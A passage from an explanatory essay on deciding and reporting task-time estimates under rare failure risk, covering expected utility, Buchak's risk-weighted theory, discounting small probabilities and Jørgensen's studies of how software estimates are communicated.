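The argument also fails when the event is so unlikely that nobody lives long enough for the results to average out. Someone who takes a one-in-a-million risk 1,000 times still has a 99.9% chance of never seeing the event. Kosonen imagines a terrible gamble that people can accept 20 million times and still be almost certain never to win. If the prize is large enough, expected value favours accepting every time, yet refusing will almost certainly turn out better. Most people will face a 5% chance of failure many times in some form, so this problem is no reason to distrust expected value in those cases.

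### Samuelson's lunch bet

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson objected to the idea that repeating a gamble many times makes it safe. He had offered some colleagues at lunch a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. Over 100 tosses, he would come out ahead if he won at least 34, which is more than 99% likely, but he could lose as much as $10,000.

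Samuelson proved that accepting the 100 bets is inconsistent if the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, he would want to refuse the last, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The condition matters a great deal. Suppose the colleague gives each dollar below his present wealth two and a half times the weight of a dollar above it. One bet is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, and he refuses. Two bets leave him $400 up a quarter of the time, $100 up half the time and $200 down a quarter of the time:

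0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 500 = +25

Someone can consistently refuse one bet but accept two if winning the first would make them glad to take the second. Samuelson warned in a footnote against extending his theorem to cases like this. Ross (1999) goes further in *Adding Risks*, arguing that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with standard theory and quite common.

Samuelson's other point holds up better. Repeating a bet makes an overall loss less likely, but it also raises the most that someone can lose. He thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1, which would have divided the risk instead of multiplying it. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss, and its owners become safer only if more of them share that loss. A firm that plans by expected hours therefore needs to check how much one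 failure, or several at once, would hurt it, even if it has many tasks.

### Expected hours and expected utility

The standard theory of choice under risk averages utility rather than hours. Utility is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is for the person choosing. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and utility uᵢ, an option's expected utility is the sum of pᵢ × uᵢ, and the theory recommends the option with the highest sum.

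This recommendation applies even to a planner who faces the risk only once. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility, even in a single decision. The most disputed condition is independence, which requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefer a 5% chance of A to a 5% chance of B when the other 95% is the same in both cases.

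Expected hours and expected utility give the same advice only when each extra hour does equal harm. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of wealth rises with its logarithm, so that a given loss hurts more when little is left. Suppose a self-employed worker's savings cover S hours of unpaid work, and a failure would use up 40 of them. The most hours h that the worker should give up to remove a 5% risk of failure satisfies

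log(S − h) = 0.95 log S + 0.05 log(S − 40)

| Savings, in hours of unpaid work | Expected loss from the failure | Most hours worth giving up to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 hours | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2 hours | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2 hours | 3.9 |
| 41 | 2 hours | 6.9 |

The worker can use expected hours even for a one-time task if they have ample savings, but if their savings barely cover the failure, protection is worth more than three times its expected hours.

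The difference is far larger when the failure ruins the planner. If 40 lost hours would bankrupt a business that is worth 2,000 hours of work to its owner, the owner loses the equivalent of 2,040 hours, and removing a 5% risk of that loss is worth up to 0.05 × 2,040 = 102 hours. This figure counts the loss of the business, which the task's duration leaves out, and it applies even if the owner doesn't dislike risk. The same loss belongs in the cost of lateness when the owner calculates a critical ratio.

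Expected utility does little to justify great caution about losses a person can easily absorb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. If they maximize expected utility, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all, which is absurd. A large company that spends 10 hours to avoid a 5% chance of losing 40 hours therefore needs some reason other than the declining value of each extra dollar.

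### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers such a reason in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to an even chance of none or two. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but won't give up a guaranteed cup without a very good chance of something better. Expected utility theory can explain these choices only if the second cup is worth less to each drinker, but the second drinker values both cups equally.

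Buchak adds a risk function r, which sets how much weight a person gives to improvements over the worst outcome. For a gamble with two outcomes, where the better one has probability p, the value is

worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², one of the functions Buchak discusses. If every hour does equal harm, the running example then counts as

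42 − 0.95² × 40 = 5.9 hours

This planner would give up as much as 3.9 hours to remove the risk, compared with 2 under expected hours. Squaring the probability gives 5.9 hours, which is also the average time for the longer of two independent attempts at the task.

Here it does matter whether the planner faces the risk once. Under the same function, 20 independent tasks judged as a group count as about 100 hours, or 5.0 each, and 200 tasks count as about 4.3 each. The extra caution shrinks as the total becomes more predictable. But a planner who judges the 20 tasks one at a time gets a total of 118 hours, so the theory also needs a rule for which decisions to judge as a group.

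Its best-known support is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In it, someone holds one of 100 lottery tickets and chooses between two payout schemes.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| First choice, option B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, option A | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
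| Second choice, option B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people pick A in the first choice and B in the second, which no expected-utility maximizer can do. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of v. Picking A in the first choice requires 0.10v > 0.11, so v must be above 1.1, but picking B in the second requires v to be below 1.1. Buchak's theory allows both, for example with r(p) = p² and v = 2. Some defenders of expected utility answer that ending up with nothing is worse in the second choice, because the person will regret having passed up a guaranteed $1 million.

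The main objection to Buchak's theory is that it can make people inconsistent over time. Take the person with r(p) = p² and v = 2, who picks B in the second choice. Suppose they then learn that they hold one of the first 11 tickets. Option A now offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, while B is worth 1, so they want to switch to A. They could have predicted this switch, and by their earlier standards it is a mistake. They would therefore rather not learn which group their ticket is in, even though the information is free.

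Supporters of such theories reply either that a person can avoid these inconsistencies or that the inconsistencies are not irrational. Even so, a planner who wants extra protection against a one-off 5% risk has a stronger case if they can point to a real harm, such as bankruptcy, than if they rely on r alone.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another proposal is to leave sufficiently unlikely outcomes out of the calculation. It began with the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, devised in 1713. In the usual version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Three players in four win $4 or less, yet the expected winnings are infinite, because each possible length of the game adds another dollar. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm makes the game's value finite, but the value becomes infinite again if the prizes are in units of utility.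 Nicolaus himself suggested counting very small probabilities as zero.

Later writers tried to say how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 in 1777, because that was roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, and healthy men of that age ignore it. Kosonen reports that Condorcet set the limit at 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37, because he thought that difference would worry nobody. Both arguments assume that it is reasonable to ignore a risk if people already do, but people ignore some risks foolishly.

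The philosopher Nicholas Smith gave a different argument in 2014. Under decision theory, people already disregard outcomes with zero probability, and since they can't be required to do this with infinite precision, each decision must have some tolerance around zero. Smith concludes that people may, but need not, ignore probabilities within that tolerance. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, says that they should, whatever the stakes, because otherwise they can end up accepting near-certain poverty for a tiny chance at a fantastic prize. Monton's own threshold for ignoring a probability is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

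A 5% failure is 500 times as likely as the events Buffon dismissed, so a planner could not ignore it under any of these limits. But planners sometimes use much higher cutoffs to shorten a list of risks, and the philosophers' objections apply equally to those cutoffs.

If a planner ignores every risk below a cutoff, the estimate depends on how finely the planner divides the risks. Suppose the cutoff is 2%, and a 2-hour task has 20 independent ways to fail, each with a 1% chance of adding 40 hours. The planner ignores all 20 and allows 2 hours, but the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%, and the mean is 10 hours. The planner would also ignore the 5% failure in the running example if it were listed as five separate causes of 1% each. In the extreme case, every order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so the rule would exclude every possible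 outcome.

One reply is to group outcomes that are equally good or bad. The 20 failures then count as a single large risk if they all add 40 hours. But if one adds 31 hours, another 32, and so on up to 50, they count as separate risks again. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* raises the same difficulty for risks to humanity's survival, where every additional second might make an outcome slightly better.

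Another reply is to limit the total probability that the planner can ignore, which would allow dropping about two of the 20 failures. Pruss (2022) objects that this doesn't settle which failures to drop. Tail discounting, one of the versions Kosonen examines, settles this by ranking all outcomes from best to worst and ignoring only the two ends, up to the cutoff. The longest failures drop out, but most of the 18% stays in the plan.

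That repairs the list, but the planner can still be inconsistent over time. Suppose a task has a 10% chance of showing a warning sign, and after a warning it has a 10% chance of failing. The overall risk is 1%, so today the planner won't spend even a minute on a backup. If the warning appears, the risk rises to 10%, and the same planner will spend up to 4 hours to remove it. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that such reversals can lead people who ignore small probabilities to pay for something they could have kept for free. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for deciding which small probabilities to keep will either recommend pursuing unlikely prizes as recklessly as the standard theory does or produce circular preferences.

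Risks also accumulate across decisions. If the 20 failures threaten 20 different tasks, a planner who considers each task alone will skip every backup and face an 18% chance of at least one failure. Nicholas Smith and Monton answer that people should judge similar choices together, and Smith adds that the cutoff can differ between decisions. This works well for one planner with 20 similar tasks.

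It works less well when different people make the decisions. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with its own operator and a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that tiny chance, nobody fires, although firing together would almost certainly have stopped the asteroid. The operators could judge their choices as a group, but then what one of them should do depends on how many others exist, even if they never meet.

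In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) conclude that using a cutoff means either ignoring risks that shouldn't be ignored, such as the certain death of a person, or needing more information and calculation than ordinary people can manage. In a later article, they respond to Aven and Seif, who defend cutoffs as useful for handling risk in practice.

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Martin Smith proposes ignoring events that would be highly abnormal, but not events that are merely improbable. A failure that regularly affects one task in 100 is not abnormal, so a planner following this rule would probably keep all 20 failures in the plan. Critics say that this rule also neglects how risks add up. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) argues that reinterpreting the theory can partly avoid the problem.

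Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers the most practical defence of ignoring very improbable outcomes. It argues that evidence is often too coarse to give such outcomes a definite probability, which can be a good reason to treat their probability as zero. Nobody can tell from experience whether a freak event has a chance of one in a billion or one in a trillion. The argument doesn't apply to a 5% chance of failure, which can be estimated reasonably well from a few hundred records of similar tasks.

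Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* observes that many otherwise plausible theories of choice have problems when extremely low probabilities are combined with extremely high values, much as a physical theory can fail at extreme speeds. Ordinary planning seldom involves such extremes, and expected value explains why most remote risks deserve little attention. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 40 hours is an expected loss of 14 seconds, less than the time it takes to discuss the risk. If the same event would destroy the 2,000-hour business, the expected loss is about 12 minutes, and a quick backup is worth making. A planner with 1,000 independent risks of this size should enter them as one line in the plan, with a combined chance of nearly 10%.

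## How should the estimate be reported to the person who will use it?

Often one person knows how frequently a task fails and another has to plan around it. A technician may know that one software update in 20 goes badly wrong but tell the customer only "about two hours". The customer's next step depends on what the technician left out and on what each of them thinks an estimate is.

### What people mean by an estimate

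In Jørgensen's *Communication of software cost estimates*, 423 software developers at 14 companies in Romania, Ukraine and Poland estimated the work-hours for four pieces of software. Each then picked the description closest to what they had meant by "estimate".

| What the developer meant by the estimate | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Time needed with no major problems, or almost none at all | 37% |
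| Most likely time | 27% |
| Time they were about as likely to exceed as not (the median) | 5% |
| Time they were unlikely to exceed | 9% |
| Could not say exactly, or meant something else | 22% |

Knowing which company the developer works for hardly helps. One company supplied 166 of the developers, and their answers varied about as much as those of the whole group. Only 43% of all the developers said they always explain what they mean, and Jørgensen suspects that some of them said so because they thought they should.

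Jørgensen also had 42 software companies estimate the same two projects and say how likely they were to exceed their own estimates. For the more complex project, 36% of the companies put that chance above 80%, while 13% put it at 40% or less. So some companies expected to exceed their estimate and others expected to stay within it, but only seven explained in writing what their figure meant. A client who thinks a best-case figure has a 50% chance of being exceeded will probably see an overrun, even if the developer estimated the best case perfectly. Estimates of benefits may be no clearer. Jørgensen reviewed more than 100 cost-benefit plans for Norwegian IT projects and found none that explained what its estimated benefits meant.

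In the running example, all four definite meanings in the table give 2 hours. The mean is 4 hours, but it wasn't among the descriptions Jørgensen offered. A customer who asks whether "2 hours" is a best case or a cautious figure could therefore get either answer and still not learn about the failure. It would be better to ask what can go wrong, how often, and how long the task then takes.

People sometimes round an estimate to hint that it is uncertain, instead of saying so. In *The Use of Precision of Software Development Effort Estimates to Communicate Uncertainty*, Jørgensen looked at 52 projects at a Norwegian software company and found that 40% of the estimates ended in a zero. In those projects, the rounding matched the typical error fairly well. But rounding can only suggest a margin around the number. A reader might take "about 2 hours" to mean anything from one and a half to two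 and a half hours, but would not take it to include 42 hours.

Vague words can also mislead. According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, someone who says that a job "can" be finished in five days tends to mean that five days is an extreme outcome, while the listener tends to hear a likely one. A worker who warns that an update "can take 42 hours" may therefore alarm a customer whose update has a 95% chance of finishing within 2 hours. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of research on public advice, reports that a phrase such as "There is some uncertainty around this estimate" may reduce trust more than a numerical range does, though the effect seems to be small.

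### Why leaving out the failure looks competent

In the same work on precision, Jørgensen asked 236 project managers and developers at six software companies to compare four imaginary developers based only on their predictions of the hours needed for the same project.

| Prediction | Most competent | Least competent | Trusted most | Trusted least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 hours | 6% | 31% | 7% | 49% |
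| 1,000 hours | 11% | 13% | 7% | 14% |
| 900 to 1,100 hours | 74% | 1% | 70% | 1% |
| 500 to 1,500 hours | 9% | 55% | 16% | 36% |

Participants clearly preferred the narrow range, and more than half took the wide one as a sign of incompetence. Jørgensen then told half of the participants that the project had taken about 800 hours and the other half that it had taken about 1,200. Both results were outside the narrow range, but 69% of the first group and 55% of the second still called that range the most accurate prediction. In each group, 52% called the wide range the least accurate, although it was the only one that contained the result.

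People may prefer a useful answer to a correct one, or they may read "900 to 1,100" as approximate and consider 800 close enough. The experiment probably exaggerates the preference, because participants saw the four predictions side by side and could pick only one for each question. A manager who has worked with a developer for years has better evidence of the developer's competence than the width of a range.

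Still, the result suggests a strong incentive to keep quiet about rare failures. Participants distrusted a range whose upper end was three times its lower end. An honest range for the running example is 2 to 42 hours, a factor of 21. A worker who says "2 hours" sounds precise and will be exactly right 19 times in 20. If a manager looks at ten of that worker's tasks, there is a 60% chance that none failed, and a colleague who kept mentioning a 40-hour failure will then look like a pessimist. When a failure does come, the first worker can call it bad luck. Competition adds to the pressure. Koval and Jansen (2022) point out in *Do You See What You Mean?* that a company that promises to be faster and cheaper may have a better chance of winning the contract.

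Customers seem to prefer a range to a single time. *How Should Time Estimates Be Structured to Increase Customer Satisfaction?* (Hu, Gaertig and Dietvorst, 2025) reports eight experiments with more than 5,300 participants, who were consistently more satisfied with a range, provided it wasn't too wide. Chicago Booth's *Late Deliveries Annoy Customers . . . but Don’t Have To* describes some of the tests, in which a food delivery app promised a meal in 45 minutes, 40 to 50, 35 to 55, or 15 to 75. People disliked the widest range, but they liked "35–55 minutes" better than "55 minutes", even though both give the same latest time. This is one reason to report a range rather than a single number padded to cover the bad case.

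These experiments measured how satisfied people were, not what they did with the information. If 15 to 75 minutes is too wide to satisfy them, 2 to 42 hours is far too wide. A range also describes the running example poorly. It suggests that the task might well take 20 hours, which never happens, and it doesn't show that 2 hours is 19 times as likely as 42. Reporting the usual time and the failure separately avoids both problems. None of these experiments tested such a report, but it keeps the definite figure that people seem to trust.

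A manager can also weaken the incentive by asking every estimator the same question about failures, so that nobody looks worse for mentioning them. Keeping records also helps, because the manager can then check the stated odds against the results. A worker who says "1 in 20" about each of 200 tasks should see about ten failures. Jørgensen advises managers to judge estimators by their relevant experience and how they made the estimate, not by the width of the range. In one of his earlier studies, the developers with the narrowest ranges were not the most accurate.

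### Do people decide better when they know the odds?

The best evidence that they do comes from a game about catching a bus. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) had 408 people each make up to 40 decisions about when to arrive at a bus stop. Players earned coins, which the researchers converted to money, for time spent on something enjoyable before leaving and for time at their destination, and lost coins for every minute at the stop. Some saw only the most likely arrival time, as in an ordinary transit app, and others got a chart or a sentence about the uncertainty.

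People chose best with a chart of 50 dots, each standing for an equally likely arrival time. Their choices earned 97% of the best possible average payoff, about 5 percentage points more than those of people who saw a single time. They also got better with practice, while people who saw a single time hardly improved. Five points is a modest gain, but the bus times formed a single cluster, so the most likely time was already a decent guide. The game doesn't show how people would handle a delay 20 times the usual wait.

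The sentences gave the chance that the bus would arrive at a stated time or later. A 60% or 99% chance helped nearly as much as the chart, but an 85% chance hardly helped. There is no obvious reason for the middle figure to do worst, and the result may be partly random. Fernandes and colleagues had included three levels because the most useful one depends on the person and the situation. The best percentile similarly depends on the user's loss function, so anyone who reports a single percentile is in effect guessing what that function is.

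Koval and Jansen tested a situation much closer to the running example. They asked 145 people how long it would take to buy three things at a grocery store and come home. The participants then estimated the length of each step of the trip, and the chance and length of eight possible surprises, four that would slow them down and four that would speed them up. A computer combined the answers into simulated trips and showed them as 20 or 50 dots. After listing the surprises, people raised their estimates by an average of 20%. After they saw the simulated trips, their estimates were 70% higher than at the start, although a few extreme answers inflate that figure and about a quarter of the participants never changed their estimates.

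So people can know the chance and size of each surprise and still fail to work them into an estimate. A report that only lists the risks has this problem because it leaves the arithmetic to the user. In the second half of the experiment, the computer did the arithmetic. The participants had to catch a train after the shopping trip, and for any departure time they could see how many times in 100 they would miss the train and how long they would wait on average. They chose departure times that led to fewer missed trains in the simulation, with only slightly longer waits. Plain text worked as well as a chart, and people took 79 seconds to decide with the text and 122 with the chart.

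The experiment shows only that the new estimates agreed better with what people had said about the risks. It can't show that the estimates were more accurate, because nobody made these trips.

Stating uncertainty may also make people trust an estimate less. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* describes parallel experiments in Norway and the United States on how to present the results of a health study. Adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made Norwegians trust the information less, but the effect among Americans was much smaller and could have been due to chance. *Anchors aweigh*, a Bank of England working paper on economic forecasts, says that surprisingly little is known about the effects of communicating uncertainty itself. For task durations, the evidence that better information improves decisions is encouraging,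 but it comes from a few online experiments.

### Four reports of the same task

The person estimating the task in the running example could report the estimate in at least four ways, all true in some sense.

| Report | What the user can do with it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| "2 hours" | Plan an ordinary day | That the task ever fails |
| "4 hours" | Add up many tasks, or decide whether one is worth doing | That no task takes 4 hours, and how long a failed one takes |
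| "95% sure of 2 hours" | Judge the chance of finishing on time | How long the other 5% take |
| "2 hours, with a 1 in 20 chance of 40 more" | Work out all of the above | How well anyone knows the "1 in 20", and whether several tasks could fail together |

An expected time of 4 hours could describe a task that always takes 4 hours or one that takes 2 hours with a 1% chance of 200 more, and those tasks need different plans. Reporting "95% sure of 2 hours" leaves out how much time a failure would add, which could be ten minutes or 400 hours.

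"95% sure" may also mean little more than "fairly sure". Jørgensen reports that software professionals give much the same ranges whether they are asked to be 75%, 80%, 90% or 98% confident. "1 in 20" can also be a guess, but it describes how often a particular event happens, which the estimator can look up or ask a colleague about.

A user can get the first three reports from the fourth, since 2 + 40/20 = 4, but can't get the fourth from any one of the others.

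### What each user needs

Someone booking a technician for one afternoon can manage with "2 hours", and "4 hours" would make them keep two extra hours free for nothing. The failure matters if they need the computer the next morning. With the two-part report, they could borrow another computer or pick a week when losing theirs would do less harm. "95% sure of 2 hours" might also prompt them to think of a backup, but they wouldn't know whether they might need it for an evening or a week.

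A contractor quoting a fixed price for 200 such jobs needs the mean. Suppose an hour of work costs the contractor $50. A contractor told "2 hours" will allow $100 per job and lose an average of $20,000 over the contract, and one told "95% sure of 2 hours" could easily do the same. A contractor told "4 hours" will allow $200 per job, which covers the average cost, but can't work out how much margin to add for bad luck without knowing the chance and size of the failure. If the failures are independent, a 90% chance of covering the cost requires allowing 960 hours in total, or $240 per job, which is a margin of $40. The contractor should also ask whether one faulty update could cause many of the jobs to fail, since that margin would then be far too small.

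The two-part report also lets the contractor charge $100 for an ordinary job and bill any failure separately. The customers would then carry the risk, so they would need to know about the 1 in 20 chance of failure before they sign the contract.

People are bad at combining risks in their heads, so the estimator should do the sum for the contractor and add "so allow 4 hours per job" to the report.

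If a manager needs 20 of these tasks finished before a launch, the best plan depends on who does them. If one worker does them in sequence, "4 hours" gives the right average total, while "2 hours" leads to a plan that will probably fail. If 20 people each do one task at the same time, "4 hours" is badly misleading, because the manager will expect everything to be ready by hour 4, but a single failure would delay the launch until hour 42. The manager can use "95% sure of 2 hours" to work out the chance that nothing fails, but not whether a failure would delay the launch by an hour or a month.

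The manager wants a report about the launch, such as "120 hours, with a 92.5% chance of making it" for the single worker. Stating the chance can also help in negotiations with whoever set the date. Durrenberger (1999), in *True estimates reduce project risk*, imagines a project manager who must deliver a reviewed specification in 15 working days, although the work takes 21 days on average, with a standard deviation of 3. By telling the client that the chance of finishing in 15 days is less than 3%, the project manager can negotiate a later date, or at least let the client decide which steps to skip. A project manager who just accepts the date may end up quietly skipping a design review to meet it.

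The last user is a self-employed worker who would go bankrupt if a task took 42 hours. "4 hours" may be the most dangerous report for this person, because it sounds as if the estimator has already allowed for trouble. A worker who could spare 10 hours would go ahead. "95% sure of 2 hours" at least shows that something can go wrong, but the worker might imagine nothing worse than a late evening. It would be sensible to report the failure first: "1 in 20 of these takes 42 hours, and the rest take 2." The worker can then look for a backup, insurance or a different job, and should also ask whether any of these tasks has taken longer than 42 hours.

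### Is a two-part report too complicated?

A supervisor who hands out dozens of routine tasks a day may not want a probability for each one, and may doubt that customers would understand it. Weather forecasters have debated the same issue for years. *People don't understand probabilities* (the full title adds "or do they?") reviews the research and finds that it suggests otherwise. The review calls this widespread belief a significant obstacle to giving people better forecasts. In the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*, the forecaster Ken Mylne argues that the public should get the range of uncertainty because it helps people make better decisions. The bus passengers and train travellers in the experiments were also members of the public, and they learned to use the odds within minutes.

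The extra work for the estimator also seems small. Durrenberger says estimating a range takes no longer than estimating a single number once people have had some practice, though he runs a company that trains people to do this. The two-part report is even easier when the chance and size of the failure are the same for every task of a given kind, because someone has to work them out only once.

The objection is more convincing when a task can fail in many ways. Few users want to read a list of 20 possible failures with a 1% chance of each. But if the failures are independent and each would add 40 hours, the estimator can report them together as "nearly a 1 in 5 chance of losing a week or more". The user rarely needs to know which part might break, unless they could help prevent it.

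People may also stop reading a warning that comes with every task and is irrelevant 19 times in 20. The supervisor could instead put one standing note at the top of the schedule: "Updates take 2 hours, but about 1 in 20 takes a week." The estimator then only has to mention tasks whose risk is clearly different, such as an update to a ten-year-old machine.
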